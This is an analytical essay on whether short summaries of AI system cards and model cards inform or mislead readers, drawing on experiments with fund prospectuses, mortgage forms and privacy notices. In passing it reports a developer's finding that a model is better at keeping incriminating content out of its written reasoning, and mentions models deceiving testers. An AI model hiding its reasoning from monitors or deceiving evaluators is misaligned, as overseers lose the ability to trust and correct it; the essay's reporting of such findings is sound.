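# Do the summaries of AI model documentation inform readers or mislead them?

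## What summary layers are, and what it means for one to mislead

Companies that build AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, how they tested it, what went wrong in testing, and which safeguards they put in place. The longest of these run to hundreds of pages. A *summary layer* is any shorter text that people read in place of the fuller document, such as the executive summary at the front, the blog post that announces the model, or a card of a few pages. People outside the companies have few other ways to learn what the tests found, so it matters a great deal whether these layers inform or mislead their readers.

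### The documents

A *model card* is a short, structured document on one AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google researchers proposed the format in 2018. Google's page *Model Cards* compares it to nutritional information on food and gives the example of a classifier that recognises dog breeds. Its card might tell a developer which photographs produce accurate results, and whether the model can handle a dog that is partly hidden or far away. Google now designs its cards for developers and other technical readers, though it thinks companies, regulators and end users can also benefit from them. Google's cards are themselves a summary layer, because according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, they summarise results that separate safety reports give in full.

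A *system card* is a developer's long report on a model as released, covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has chapters on topics ranging from biological weapons to coding benchmarks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as web pages and revised it within a week. Many people also call these long reports model cards.

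A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic issued one in February 2026 and another in August. Its system cards then describe how a new model changes the latest report's analysis, so readers need both the report and the system card to follow the whole argument.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a top claim (say, that a model is safe enough to offer to the public) into narrower claims that would together establish it, and ties each to evidence. Risk reports come close to this form. Google DeepMind has made safety cases part of its release process under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its protocols for severe risks. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a digest from a site that tracks company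 policies, an internal governance body must approve a documented case before any model goes into broad deployment. If a company keeps the argument private, the conclusion is the only layer outsiders see.

### Who reads them, and how much there is to read

Customers probably first learn about a model from its launch post, where safety is one topic among many. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has eight headings, one of which is safety and alignment. Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the post for the June model, Anthropic gave its alignment assessment one short paragraph, described the level of misaligned behaviour as low, and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

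Policymakers read the documents partly to check whether a company has kept its promises, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since made some of those promises legal duties. Journalists use them for headlines. OpenAI put a seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) above the GPT-6 Astra system card, and the fifth point gave the unwelcome news that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The next day, The Next Web published *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), with a headline adding that the model "admits it is better at hiding". Other AI companies use the documents to find their rivals' scores. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competing models from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards.

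Safety researchers and specialist commentators read most closely, but even they skip parts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, gives the length of the Fable 5 card as 319 pages (the last numbered page in the corrected edition is 317) and concedes that at some point one has to say "okay sure" and move on. The executive summary takes up pages 3 and 4. At two minutes a page, the whole card would take more than ten hours to read and the summary four minutes. Mowshowitz's review adds another summary layer, an "Executive Summary Of Their Executive Summary". By November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz was concentrating on what was new in each card.

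The cards have grown quickly but unevenly. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared the documents of seven companies. It counted 122 pages for Anthropic's Claude 4, 31.5 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 17 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.5 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Fable 5 card, about a year later, was about 2.6 times as long as Claude 4's. The card for Fable 5's September successor was shorter, at "200+" pages according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Page counts are a crude measure. The last eleven pages of the Fable 5 card, for example, are an appendix that ends in a list of blocked web addresses, which no summary needs to mention. Still, hardly any purchaser or legislator will read 300 pages about a model that its maker will replace within months.

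### Three questions that people run together

People who call a summary misleading may be making any of three complaints. Critics and defenders both tend to treat evidence about one complaint as if it settled the others.

An auditor can check whether a summary matches the full document by comparing the two texts, without testing any readers. The auditor lists the important findings in the full document and calculates the summary's *retention*, the share of those findings it includes with their size and direction intact. A mismatch can make the developer look worse. In the June 11 edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the executive summary rated alignment risk "low" where the body rated it "very low", and Anthropic corrected the summary two weeks later.

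*Do a summary's readers end up with true beliefs?* Answering this requires testing readers, usually with a *comprehension test*, an experiment in which people read a document and then answer factual questions about it.

*Do they decide better?* This takes a decision that researchers can observe, plus some standard for what a good one would have been.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron 2 with a 200-page system card. Across all requests, harmful answers have fallen from 2 in 100 with Heron 1 to 1 in 100 with Heron 2, but wrong answers to questions about drug doses have risen from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100. A hospital pharmacy that would use the model almost entirely for dose questions has to choose between the two versions.

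- Summary A opens with "harmful answers down by half". Its last line, after six other results, is "dosing error 6% (previously 2%)". An auditor who compares the texts finds nothing missing. But of 100 pharmacists who read it, 70 come away thinking that Heron 2 is the safer model for their work. The summary matches the document and leaves most of its readers with a false belief.
- Summary B is a single sentence: "For questions about doses, keep using Heron 1." It contains neither result, so it retains almost nothing, and its readers could not say whether Heron 2 gets 3 doses in 100 wrong or 30. They choose the right model anyway.
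- Summary C is so clear that every pharmacist answers every question about it correctly. The hospital's contract moves it to Heron 2 regardless. The readers' beliefs are true and the decision is no better.

So high retention is weak evidence that readers understood anything, and a summary isn't necessarily bad if a study finds that it didn't change decisions. Summary B is hard to judge because it is very good advice for one pharmacy but useless to a regulator, who has no doses to check and wants to know how large the problem is.

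### Materiality, and true sentences that mislead

Measuring retention requires first deciding which findings count. The standard source for how to decide this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to acquire all its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the statement left out. The federal rule at issue bars false statements of material fact. It also bars leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the statements that were made misleading.

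The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this too loose. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion requires "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Nobody has to prove that the fact would have changed a vote, only that it would have mattered in the shareholder's deliberations or, in the opinion's other wording, "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. Marshall rejected the looser test because managers afraid of liability for every omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", a concern relevant to 300-page system cards.

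The Court kept to this test in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). A drug manufacturer had argued for a bright-line rule that reports of harm to users were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in harm. The Court rejected that rule, as the law firm Proskauer recounts in its note *Supreme Court rejects bright lines materiality test*. By the same reasoning, a few transcripts in which a model deceives its testers could be material even if no one can reliably estimate how often it does so.

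Applied to AI, a *material finding* is one that a reasonable reader would probably consider important to the decision at hand. It is an *adverse finding* if it makes the product look riskier or worse than its predecessor or its rivals. The most common kind is a *regression*, a result on which a new model does worse than an earlier one. Whether a finding is material depends on the reader's decision. If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, that is material to a safety regulator but of little interest to a firm choosing a translation tool, so the same summary can serve the firm well and the regulator badly.

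*TSC* also shows how true sentences might mislead. The joint statement reported that an investment bank, Hornblower & Weeks-Hemphill, Noyes, considered the deal fair, in part because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over market prices. Two weeks after giving that opinion, the bank explained in a letter that it had valued the National warrants at about $3.50 each. They were trading at $5.25 shortly before the statement went out. At the prices printed in the statement, the premium on TSC common stock was $2.94 a share, or 22%. If only the warrant price is changed to the bank's figure, the premium falls to 31 cents, or 2%. The appeals court concluded that the companies had disclosed only the good news.

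The Supreme Court reversed. The letter only explained the reasoning behind an opinion the bank had already given, and at the prices of early October, when the companies set the terms, the premium was 14% even with warrants at $3.50. The Court left for trial whether shareholders would really have done the more flattering calculation and whether the difference was material. Leaving those questions open seems right both as law and as method, because the wording of a text alone can't show what readers inferred from it.

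A summary can mislead through what readers infer from it. Someone who reads two pages in place of 300 has to assume that the writer picked out what mattered most and would have included any serious problem. If the dosing line were deleted from Summary A, every remaining sentence would still be true, but a pharmacist who made that assumption would believe something false. A writer can get much the same effect without deleting anything, by opening with the good result and its number, then describing the bad result with a vague adjective near the end. This is *selective emphasis*, which means giving favourable findings more room, prominence or precision than adverse ones, without stating anything false. A team that is proud of its model may well write this way by default, without any bad intent.

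### Findings that the full document never contained

Sometimes a summary lacks safety findings because there were none to summarise. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report on DeepSeek's R1 model, and no relevant card at all for xAI's Grok 3. Even a careful summary of the R1 report would have contained no safety results, so its retention of safety findings would be zero out of zero.

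British lawmakers' complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned the model card itself, so a better summary would not have resolved it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the company had released the model without a model card. Google later published a card, which the lawmakers called "minimal" and criticized for lacking "any substantive detail about external evaluations", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments.

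An auditor can catch a finding that the summary left out by comparing the summary with the document. If the document left it out too, the auditor needs an outside source, such as an earlier promise, a legal checklist, a rival's card or an independent test. One case in between is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, where the entry for known limitations only refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Readers have to open that card to find the limitations and then trust that they still apply.

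Even the full 317-page document can be seen as a summary layer, because it is also a selection from something larger. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an independent essay on the cards and safety reports of four companies, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. Where readers can't do this, they get "a summary of institutional judgement" that they can trace only partly to the company's decision record.

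### What other fields can teach, and where the analogy is weak

Much of the best evidence on summary layers comes from mutual funds, mortgages, company earnings and medicines, where researchers have given people summaries and measured what they understood and chose. The AI literature has much less of this research. As with AI models, the seller or sponsor in these fields knows far more about the product than the reader does, has a stake in how it looks, and writes both the long document and the summary above it, while the reader has little time.

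Disclosure research, though, has mostly studied people choosing for themselves, such as a household picking a fund or a patient weighing a drug. The readers of a system card include lawmakers, reporters and engineers, many of whom pass on what they learn. Experts should be harder to mislead, and one of them may catch an error on behalf of other readers. But an intermediary who misreads a summary passes the mistake on to people who have read neither the summary nor the full document.

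The science is also less settled. A fund's fee has an agreed formula, so a comprehension test can mark an answer about it right or wrong, but no comparable formula exists for how aligned a model is. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A test can establish whether readers of such a card know what OpenAI reported, but it is much harder to tell whether their beliefs about the model are true, because the developer may not know the truth either.

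And there is often no single purchase to measure. An investor either buys a fund or doesn't, but a legislator who reads a safety overview may write a letter, vote on a bill a year later, or do nothing, and a company that buys access to a model can switch to another the following month. The documents also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after the one for Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks after that.

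These weaknesses affect some of the borrowed evidence more than the rest. Results about attention, such as whether people notice a bad number when it comes last, probably carry over fairly well, since lawmakers and engineers also skim. Results about choices carry over worst. For example, a study of whether a shorter prospectus changed what investors bought is only a loose guide to what a shorter safety document would do for a regulator.

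## The mutual fund summary prospectus

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy stocks or bonds. In the United States, it must give investors a prospectus, a legal document on the fund's aims, risks, costs and past returns that sometimes runs to hundreds of pages. In January 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, issued *Enhanced Disclosure and New Prospectus Delivery Option*, which lets funds send investors a *summary prospectus* of a few pages instead, as long as they put the full document on a website and send it to anyone who asks. The SEC, rather than the fund, decides what the summary must cover, including fees, risks and past returns. It requires the same key information, in plain English and a standard order, at the front of every full prospectus.

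According to a 2006 industry survey, two-thirds of investors did not read the prospectus before buying. The SEC expected the summary prospectus to "improve investors' ability to make informed investment decisions" and so make US capital markets more efficient and competitive. In *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds* (2022), the SEC estimated that about 92% of funds used summary prospectuses.

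### The Harvard experiment

The SEC had experimental evidence before it adopted the rule. Beshears, Choi and colleagues learned of the proposal in January 2008, ran an experiment in February and sent the agency their preliminary results, according to their paper *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2011).

They analysed the choices of 186 non-faculty Harvard employees. They had recruited 314 people but excluded the rest, nearly all because of errors in the printed materials. Including them does not change the overall results. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four real stock funds and another $100,000 among four real bond funds. Half were investing for one month and half for one year. Everyone was paid $20 plus 0.1% of the final value of one of their two portfolios, so a portfolio that ended at $100,000 added $100. Which portfolio counted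 depended on whether the high temperature at Boston's Logan Airport on a future date was even or odd.

The researchers randomly assigned 62 people to each of three groups. One group got only the full prospectuses, another got only summaries that the researchers wrote to the SEC's proposed specifications, and the third got the summaries and could ask for the full versions. Very few people asked, so the researchers pooled the two groups that received summaries.

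People with summaries took 22.5 minutes on average to make both decisions, against 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses. The fees they paid, as a percentage of the money invested, barely differed:

| Portfolio and holding period | Full prospectus | Summary | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, one month | 2.92% | 3.16% | +0.24 (0.21) |
| Stocks, one year | 3.86% | 4.18% | +0.31 (0.23) |
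| Bonds, one month | 3.11% | 3.21% | +0.10 (0.25) |
| Bonds, one year | 3.54% | 3.37% | −0.17 (0.21) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction. But a large improvement is unlikely, because the 95% confidence intervals for the stock portfolios rule out a fee reduction of more than about 0.2 points. Readers of the summaries also spread their money across funds in much the same way and picked funds with similar past returns.

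The summary did not measurably change readers' confidence either. Of the summary readers, 26% said they were "less than confident" about their bond choices, compared with 37% of prospectus readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Paying a sales charge for one month

The clearest mistakes concerned *loads*, which are sales charges. Many US funds offer the same portfolio in two classes of shares. In the experiment, Class A shares had a load of 1.75% to 5.75% at purchase. Class C shares had no load at purchase, but they had higher annual expenses and a 1% charge for selling within a year. Every menu offered two funds of each class.

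Suppose someone puts $100,000 into Class A shares with a 3.75% load and annual expenses of 1.2%. If they sell after a month, they have paid $3,750 for the load and about $100 in expenses. In Class C shares with annual expenses of 2%, they would have paid about $170 in expenses and $1,000 when they sold. Class A can still be the better deal for a long-term investor, because saving 0.8% a year makes up for the load in a little under five years.

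Participants who were investing for one month still chose funds with loads that averaged 3.00%, 2 percentage points more than the cheapest combination available. On a real $100,000 investment, the difference would be $2,000.

The investors could have expected better returns from the more expensive fund. An investor who pays 2% more at the start has $98 invested for every $100 in the cheaper fund, so the expensive fund has to grow 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as much to catch up. That is conceivable over a year. If the cheaper fund returns 10%, the expensive one needs about 12%. Over a month, the expensive fund has to make up the same 2% in a twelfth of the time, which compounds to (1/0.98)¹², or about 1.27, over a year. If the cheaper fund grows at 10% a year, the expensive one has to grow at about 40%. Beshears and colleagues, who measure returns in logarithms, put the gap at 24 percentage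 points and call it implausible. Past one-year returns had a standard deviation of only 7 points across the stock funds on offer and 2 points across the bond funds.

The summary did not prevent the mistake, even though fees are one of its required headings. For stock portfolios, summary readers chose front-end loads averaging 2.56% when investing for a month and 2.58% when investing for a year, so the investment's length seems not to have affected their choice. When participants rated 11 factors in their decisions, fees ranked sixth with either document, behind past returns and the fund's objectives. Readers also have to combine the load with their holding period to see what it will cost them, and shortening the document doesn't help them do that.

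The low stakes weaken the result somewhat. Participants were paid 0.1% of their portfolio, so the unnecessary 2% cost each of them about $2, and some may not have thought avoiding it was worth the effort. The researchers think people either did not understand loads or did not take them into account.

### Later short forms

Some later forms did improve choices, apparently because of how they presented a number rather than because they were short. Australian retirement plans must publish a one-page "dashboard" of returns, risk and fees. *Flicking the Switch* (Thorp, Bateman and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal article 2020) tested the official page and simpler versions on more than 1,800 plan members. Each member made 20 successive choices between two imaginary plans. One plan started better and the other overtook it around halfway, so someone who used the dashboard well would switch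 exactly once.

More than 75% of people switched once when the gap between the plans came from fees, which the official page gives in dollars. Only about 21% did when a gap of the same size came from investment returns, which the page plots on a crowded graph. When the researchers replaced the graph with plain percentages, about two-thirds switched once, and the losses from picking the worse plan fell by around a third. The gain was up to 0.5% of the final balance, or about 775 Australian dollars on a typical balance of 155,000.

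The same redesign also changed fees from dollars to percentages so readers could compare them with returns. But where fees were the difference between the plans, this change cut the share of people who said they used the fee information from 59% to 36%, made many slower to leave the expensive plan, and raised losses by about 0.1% of the balance. The Australian regulator's own testing consisted of eight focus groups and three interviews about what people liked and understood. It could not have caught a problem like this because nobody observed people choosing.

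The result on returns may not carry over to real investing, because in the experiment the plan that pulled ahead stayed ahead. Real past returns are a much weaker guide to the future, so a form that gets people to follow them faster won't necessarily make them richer. The fee result doesn't have this weakness. Even with a short form of five prescribed items, a third of participants' choices in *As easy as pie*, a laboratory experiment, were unrelated to any of the items.

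Comprehension has improved more reliably. *Matter of fact-sheets* (Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports randomised trials by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of factsheets on how sustainable an investment is. Well-designed factsheets helped people understand this information better than the standard documents alone, and one page apparently worked no better than two and a half. In an Australian government trial, simpler descriptions of retirement income products raised comprehension and made people more likely to choose the product on offer. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Supporting Retirees in Retirement Income Planning* (2025) suggests that such descriptions help people choose what they prefer. That may be so, but an effective advertisement that was also informative would produce the same two results.

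For newer US forms, much of the evidence is readers' opinions. Form CRS is a short summary in which brokers and investment advisers describe their services, fees and conflicts of interest. The research organisation RAND tested a draft for the SEC in 2018. Nearly 90% of people surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions, but interviews showed that participants had not absorbed what they read, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. PLANADVISER's *SEC Publishes Favorable CRS Form User Testing Results* explains that the survey could not have revealed this because it asked people to rate their own comprehension. The Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report* adds that RAND tested no alternative design. SEC chairman Jay Clayton still said the results supported the agency's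 efforts. Separate tests by Kleimann Communications Group found investors confused and possibly misled, according to the Consumer Federation of America, which co-commissioned the tests.

The SEC again relied partly on opinions when it shortened the reports that funds send to existing shareholders. The average annual report had reached 134 pages. Before adopting the change, the SEC published a sample of the new "tailored" report, and one commenter had a market research firm show it to more than 2,000 investors. Of these, 91% said it would be useful and 78% thought the length about right. The SEC also had an experiment on how people respond to one element of the report, performance benchmarks. A comment letter had urged it to test the proposed changes themselves, before or after adopting them.

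The tailored reports now often run to two or three pages, according to ICI's *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right*. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, surveyed asset managers in summer 2025, and 68% said that producing a separate report for each share class doesn't materially help investors. Their view is weak evidence because asset managers pay for these reports, and it doesn't show whether a shareholder can now find the fee.

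Britain is giving firms more freedom. Under the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), a new product summary will fully replace the existing templates for retail investments on 8 June 2027. Firms will design it themselves but must include standardised information on costs, risk and return, and past performance. Consumer tests supported a single headline cost figure, and the FCA decided that this figure should cover only ongoing costs. Firms must disclose one-off costs, such as entry charges, but need not include them in the headline figure. One sensible reason to leave them out is that a one-off charge doesn't fit well in a yearly figure. But entry charges are what the Harvard participants got wrong, and a British investor who reads only the headline figure won't see them.

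The newest British evidence, the FCA's *Review of how well pre-sale investment disclosure documents work for consumers* (2026), covers the old documents. It rated only 6% of 132 documents as plain English on a standard readability formula, and all 172 documents in a wider sample fell below a software benchmark for school-leaver understanding. These scores describe the text and can't show what a reader would learn or choose. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Response to FCA CP24/30* (2025) had asked for more useful evidence, from tests before and after launch of how the new rules affect people's behaviour and decisions.

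### Whether saving time is enough

Beshears and colleagues count the time saved as a benefit. People with the summary spent 8.7 fewer minutes (28%) choosing, and their choices were no worse. Funds also spend less on paper, printing and postage. This is a fair defence of the short form, since a document that leads people to the same decision in less time is better.

For someone who values their time at $40 an hour, the 8.7 minutes saved are worth about $6, while the unnecessary load would cost $2,000 on a real $100,000 portfolio. Many investors would never have spent the 31 minutes. ICI's *Focus on Funds* describes a survey of about 1,200 fund investors in which 81% remembered receiving the old shareholder reports, and many said they often threw them out. A summary can't save these people much time, but it might get them to read something. The Harvard experiment couldn't measure that benefit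 because all participants received the documents and were paid to choose.

The defence also depends on who decides what the summary contains. The summaries at Harvard followed the SEC's outline, so they had to include the fees. Beshears and colleagues contrast their result with a 2008 experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, who used much briefer summaries that emphasised comparisons with similar funds. Those summaries made people more sensitive to past performance, although the funds were fictional and participants only rated them. An AI developer writing its own launch post has no such outline, and a post that left out a serious regression would save readers just as much time.

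## Mortgage forms and layered privacy notices

US mortgage forms are probably the clearest case in which redesigning a document left its readers better informed. Borrowers given a redesigned form answered many more questions correctly, whereas the summary prospectus saved investors time without measurably improving their choices. Short privacy notices on websites have done much worse. Readers finish them faster but often come away with the wrong answer, and people often don't read them at all.

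### A redesigned mortgage form

In 2005, Americans applying for a mortgage received two federal disclosures, one covering the cost of the credit and one estimating the settlement costs, which are the fees for completing the loan. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested these forms for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. They first interviewed 36 recent borrowers and checked what the borrowers believed about their loans against the loan papers. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they thought, or had penalties they didn't know about. Some apparently found out during the interview.

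The researchers then designed a three-page form, with all the key costs on the first page and the details on the other two. They started from what a borrower needs to know rather than what the law required, and left out figures that confused people.

They tested the prototype form on 819 recent borrowers in 12 places across the country. Half used the existing forms and half used the prototype, both for two invented loans. The 21 questions about simple loans and 25 about complex ones asked people to compare the loans, find particular amounts, and work out whether a loan had features such as a penalty for early repayment. People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. The gain was larger for complex loans (56% to 78%) than for simple ones (66% to 82%).

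The averages hide large differences between questions:

| What people had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which loan cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Large final "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |
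| Annual percentage rate (APR) | 20% | 5% |
| Why the APR and interest rate can differ | 79% | 59% |

Some of the gain came from new information. For example, the law didn't require the existing forms to give a total for all the up-front charges, so readers apparently had to add them up themselves. The prototype also had clearer wording and a new layout, so the experiment can't show how much the summary page alone contributed.

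The balloon payment result is the most worrying. On a sample of the prototype, the borrower pays $1,254.95 a month for 119 months and then owes a final payment of $190,568.38, which is more than the original loan. The first page shows that amount and when it is due. But 30% of the people who used the prototype in the test still missed the balloon payment, the same share as with the old forms. So putting a bad fact and its number on the first page doesn't guarantee that readers will notice it.

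The two APR rows show that people can find a number without understanding it. The APR expresses interest and other finance charges as one yearly rate. With the prototype, 95% of people could find it, but only 41% knew why it might differ from the interest rate.

### The form that borrowers now receive

In 2010, Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to combine the two sets of disclosures. The bureau tested its designs in ten small-scale rounds before formally proposing them in 2012. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports a controlled experiment on 858 people in 20 places. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years, and the rest hadn't but intended to within two years.

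Participants answered 59.3% of 39 key questions correctly with the old forms and 76.2% with the new ones. When they compared two loan offers, the scores were 57.3% and 81.4%. The improvement was similar for experienced and inexperienced borrowers, and for easy and difficult loans.

The CFPB wrote the questions and answer key for the test of its own form, which could have biased the result. However, it drew the topics from researchers and consumer advocates, and the gain was about as large as the one the FTC had found with a different form.

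The experiment also uncovered a mistake in the new form. The old forms did better on four questions, and the difference was statistically significant for one, about closing costs. The CFPB worked out why people were getting that question wrong, changed the form and tested the change on consumers before issuing the final rule. That test was qualitative, so there is no new score to show how well the change worked. In *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers*, the bureau accepts that cutting pages while adding confusion would have been wrong.

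Both experiments took place in quiet rooms, but Lacko and Pappalardo point out that real borrowers may face a rushed closing, a stack of other papers and sellers who want to obscure the costs. Neither experiment shows whether people with the better form later got cheaper mortgages.

### An accurate line that misled borrowers

A few years earlier, the same two FTC economists had found that adding a true fact to a form could make its readers worse off. The form disclosed a payment that mortgage brokers receive from lenders. Each lender has a "par" interest rate, at which it will pay a broker $100,000 for a $100,000 loan. If the broker arranges the loan at a higher rate, the lender pays more, perhaps $102,500 for a rate three-quarters of a point above par. The extra $2,500 is the *yield spread premium*, which the broker can keep or use to reduce the borrower's fees.

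In 2002, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) worried that brokers were steering people into expensive loans and keeping the premium, so it proposed that brokers disclose the premium to borrowers. Lenders who dealt with borrowers directly could earn the same money from a high-rate loan but would not have to report it.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposal on 517 people in eight shopping malls. Nearly all had taken out a mortgage in the past three years or were shopping for one. One pair of loans they saw was labelled only "G" and "R". Both loans were for $150,000 over 30 years at 5.75%, with a monthly payment of $875.

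| | Loan G (broker) | Loan R (direct lender) |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge before the premium | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Yield spread premium | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Origination charge the borrower pays | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other settlement charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total settlement charges | $2,200 | $2,500 |

The totals show that Loan G is $300 cheaper. But someone who compares only the top row will think it is $2,800 more expensive. Someone who sees the premium as an extra fee rather than a credit will make the same mistake.

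The control groups saw only origination charges of $1,200 and $1,500, without the premium or the $4,300 figure. About 90% of them correctly identified Loan G as cheaper, compared with 63% to 72% of people who saw the premium, depending on the wording. In the control groups, at most 3% said they would choose Loan R, compared with 16% to 27% in the other groups.

In a second pair, the two loans cost the same. When the forms didn't show the premium, at least 95% of people recognised this. With the premium shown, only 49% to 57% did, and most of those who got it wrong thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. Moving the premium to a second page didn't solve the problem, and neither did a description drafted by FTC staff.

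The researchers used shortened forms so that people would notice the premium, which would probably mislead fewer borrowers in a thick stack of papers. But the result is still strong evidence that more disclosure isn't always safer. Borrowers needed to know the total they would pay, and the premium drew their attention away from it.

The comparison was also uneven, because the direct lender's $0 meant only that it had nothing it was required to report. AI developers could face the same problem. If one company reports how often its model deceived testers and a rival never ran the test, readers comparing the two summaries may well conclude that the first model is less honest.

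### Layered privacy notices

A *layered notice* is a short page about how a company uses personal data, with a link to the full privacy policy. The short page has standard headings, but the company writes the text under each. The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised the format. By 2005, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies were using layered notices, and European privacy regulators supported them.

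In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested whether people could use layered privacy notices. Each of 749 internet users saw one policy, with the company's name changed to "Acme", and answered questions about it. Some saw the full policy of one of six companies. Others saw a layered notice, which was either Microsoft's, IBM's, or one the researchers had made for the publisher O'Reilly. The rest saw a report from Privacy Finder, a tool that turns a company's machine-readable privacy statement into standard sentences.

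The hardest question was whether the company could use a customer's phone number for telemarketing. People with the full policy took 8.2 minutes on average, and 39% got it right. People with layered notices took 5.7 minutes, but only 28% got it right. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%. Privacy Finder's readers were about as fast as the layered group, at 5.5 minutes, and 61% got it right.

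Microsoft's layered notice did especially badly. Only 16% of its readers answered the telemarketing question correctly, against 41% of those who had Microsoft's full policy. That is far below chance, which suggests that people weren't simply guessing. Because the short page didn't mention telemarketing, they may have concluded that the company didn't do it, or that the policy didn't cover it.

Some results were better. O'Reilly's layered notice scored slightly higher than its full policy on telemarketing, and it did very well on the question of whether the company offered a link to opt out of marketing emails. The short page gave this information, and 92% of readers answered correctly in an average of 2.2 minutes. Readers of the full policy were about as accurate but took 3.4 minutes. Microsoft's short page also had an opt-out link, but it was labeled only "Web form", and 18% of readers answered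 correctly. A short page can evidently work well for facts it states clearly.

Layered notices have trouble with questions the short page doesn't answer, because they depend on readers going to the full policy. McDonald and colleagues didn't report how many people clicked through, but inferred from the wrong answers that few did. Some may have opened the full policy and missed the answer, since everyone had trouble finding it there. But the inference is plausible, because in earlier tests of Privacy Finder the researchers had seen that people rarely expanded its links for more detail. For this study, they put all of Privacy Finder's information on one page.

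Outside experiments, people open these documents even less. A technical report by the Behavioural Insights Team cites estimates that between less than 1% and about 20% of online users open terms or privacy policies. The team's guide for British businesses based on the experiments in that report, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), lists expandable summaries among the techniques with little or no supportive evidence.

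People were less accurate when using layered notices but didn't realise it, and rated these notices easier to understand than the other formats (4.8 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale).

### Notices that nobody uses

The people in that study had to look for answers, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested notices that people see on the way to another task. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour and randomly varied the privacy notice that people saw first. Techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for simplifying notices had little or no effect on what people understood, what rights they thought they had, or how much they were willing to disclose.

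University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the content of the notice mattered little. The survey was supposedly for research on treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Six versions of the notice varied in readability but contained the same alarming policy: the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them especially secure. Respondents were generally pleased with this policy, and members of a control group who saw only a blank screen were satisfied too.

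Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so the two researchers circulated their draft before collecting any data to reduce suspicion about a result that matched their expectations. In his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency*, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that people shared just as much personal information when they saw a simple warning box similar to a nutrition label. He concluded that disclosure has failed in every area of consumer protection and that simplifying it won't help.

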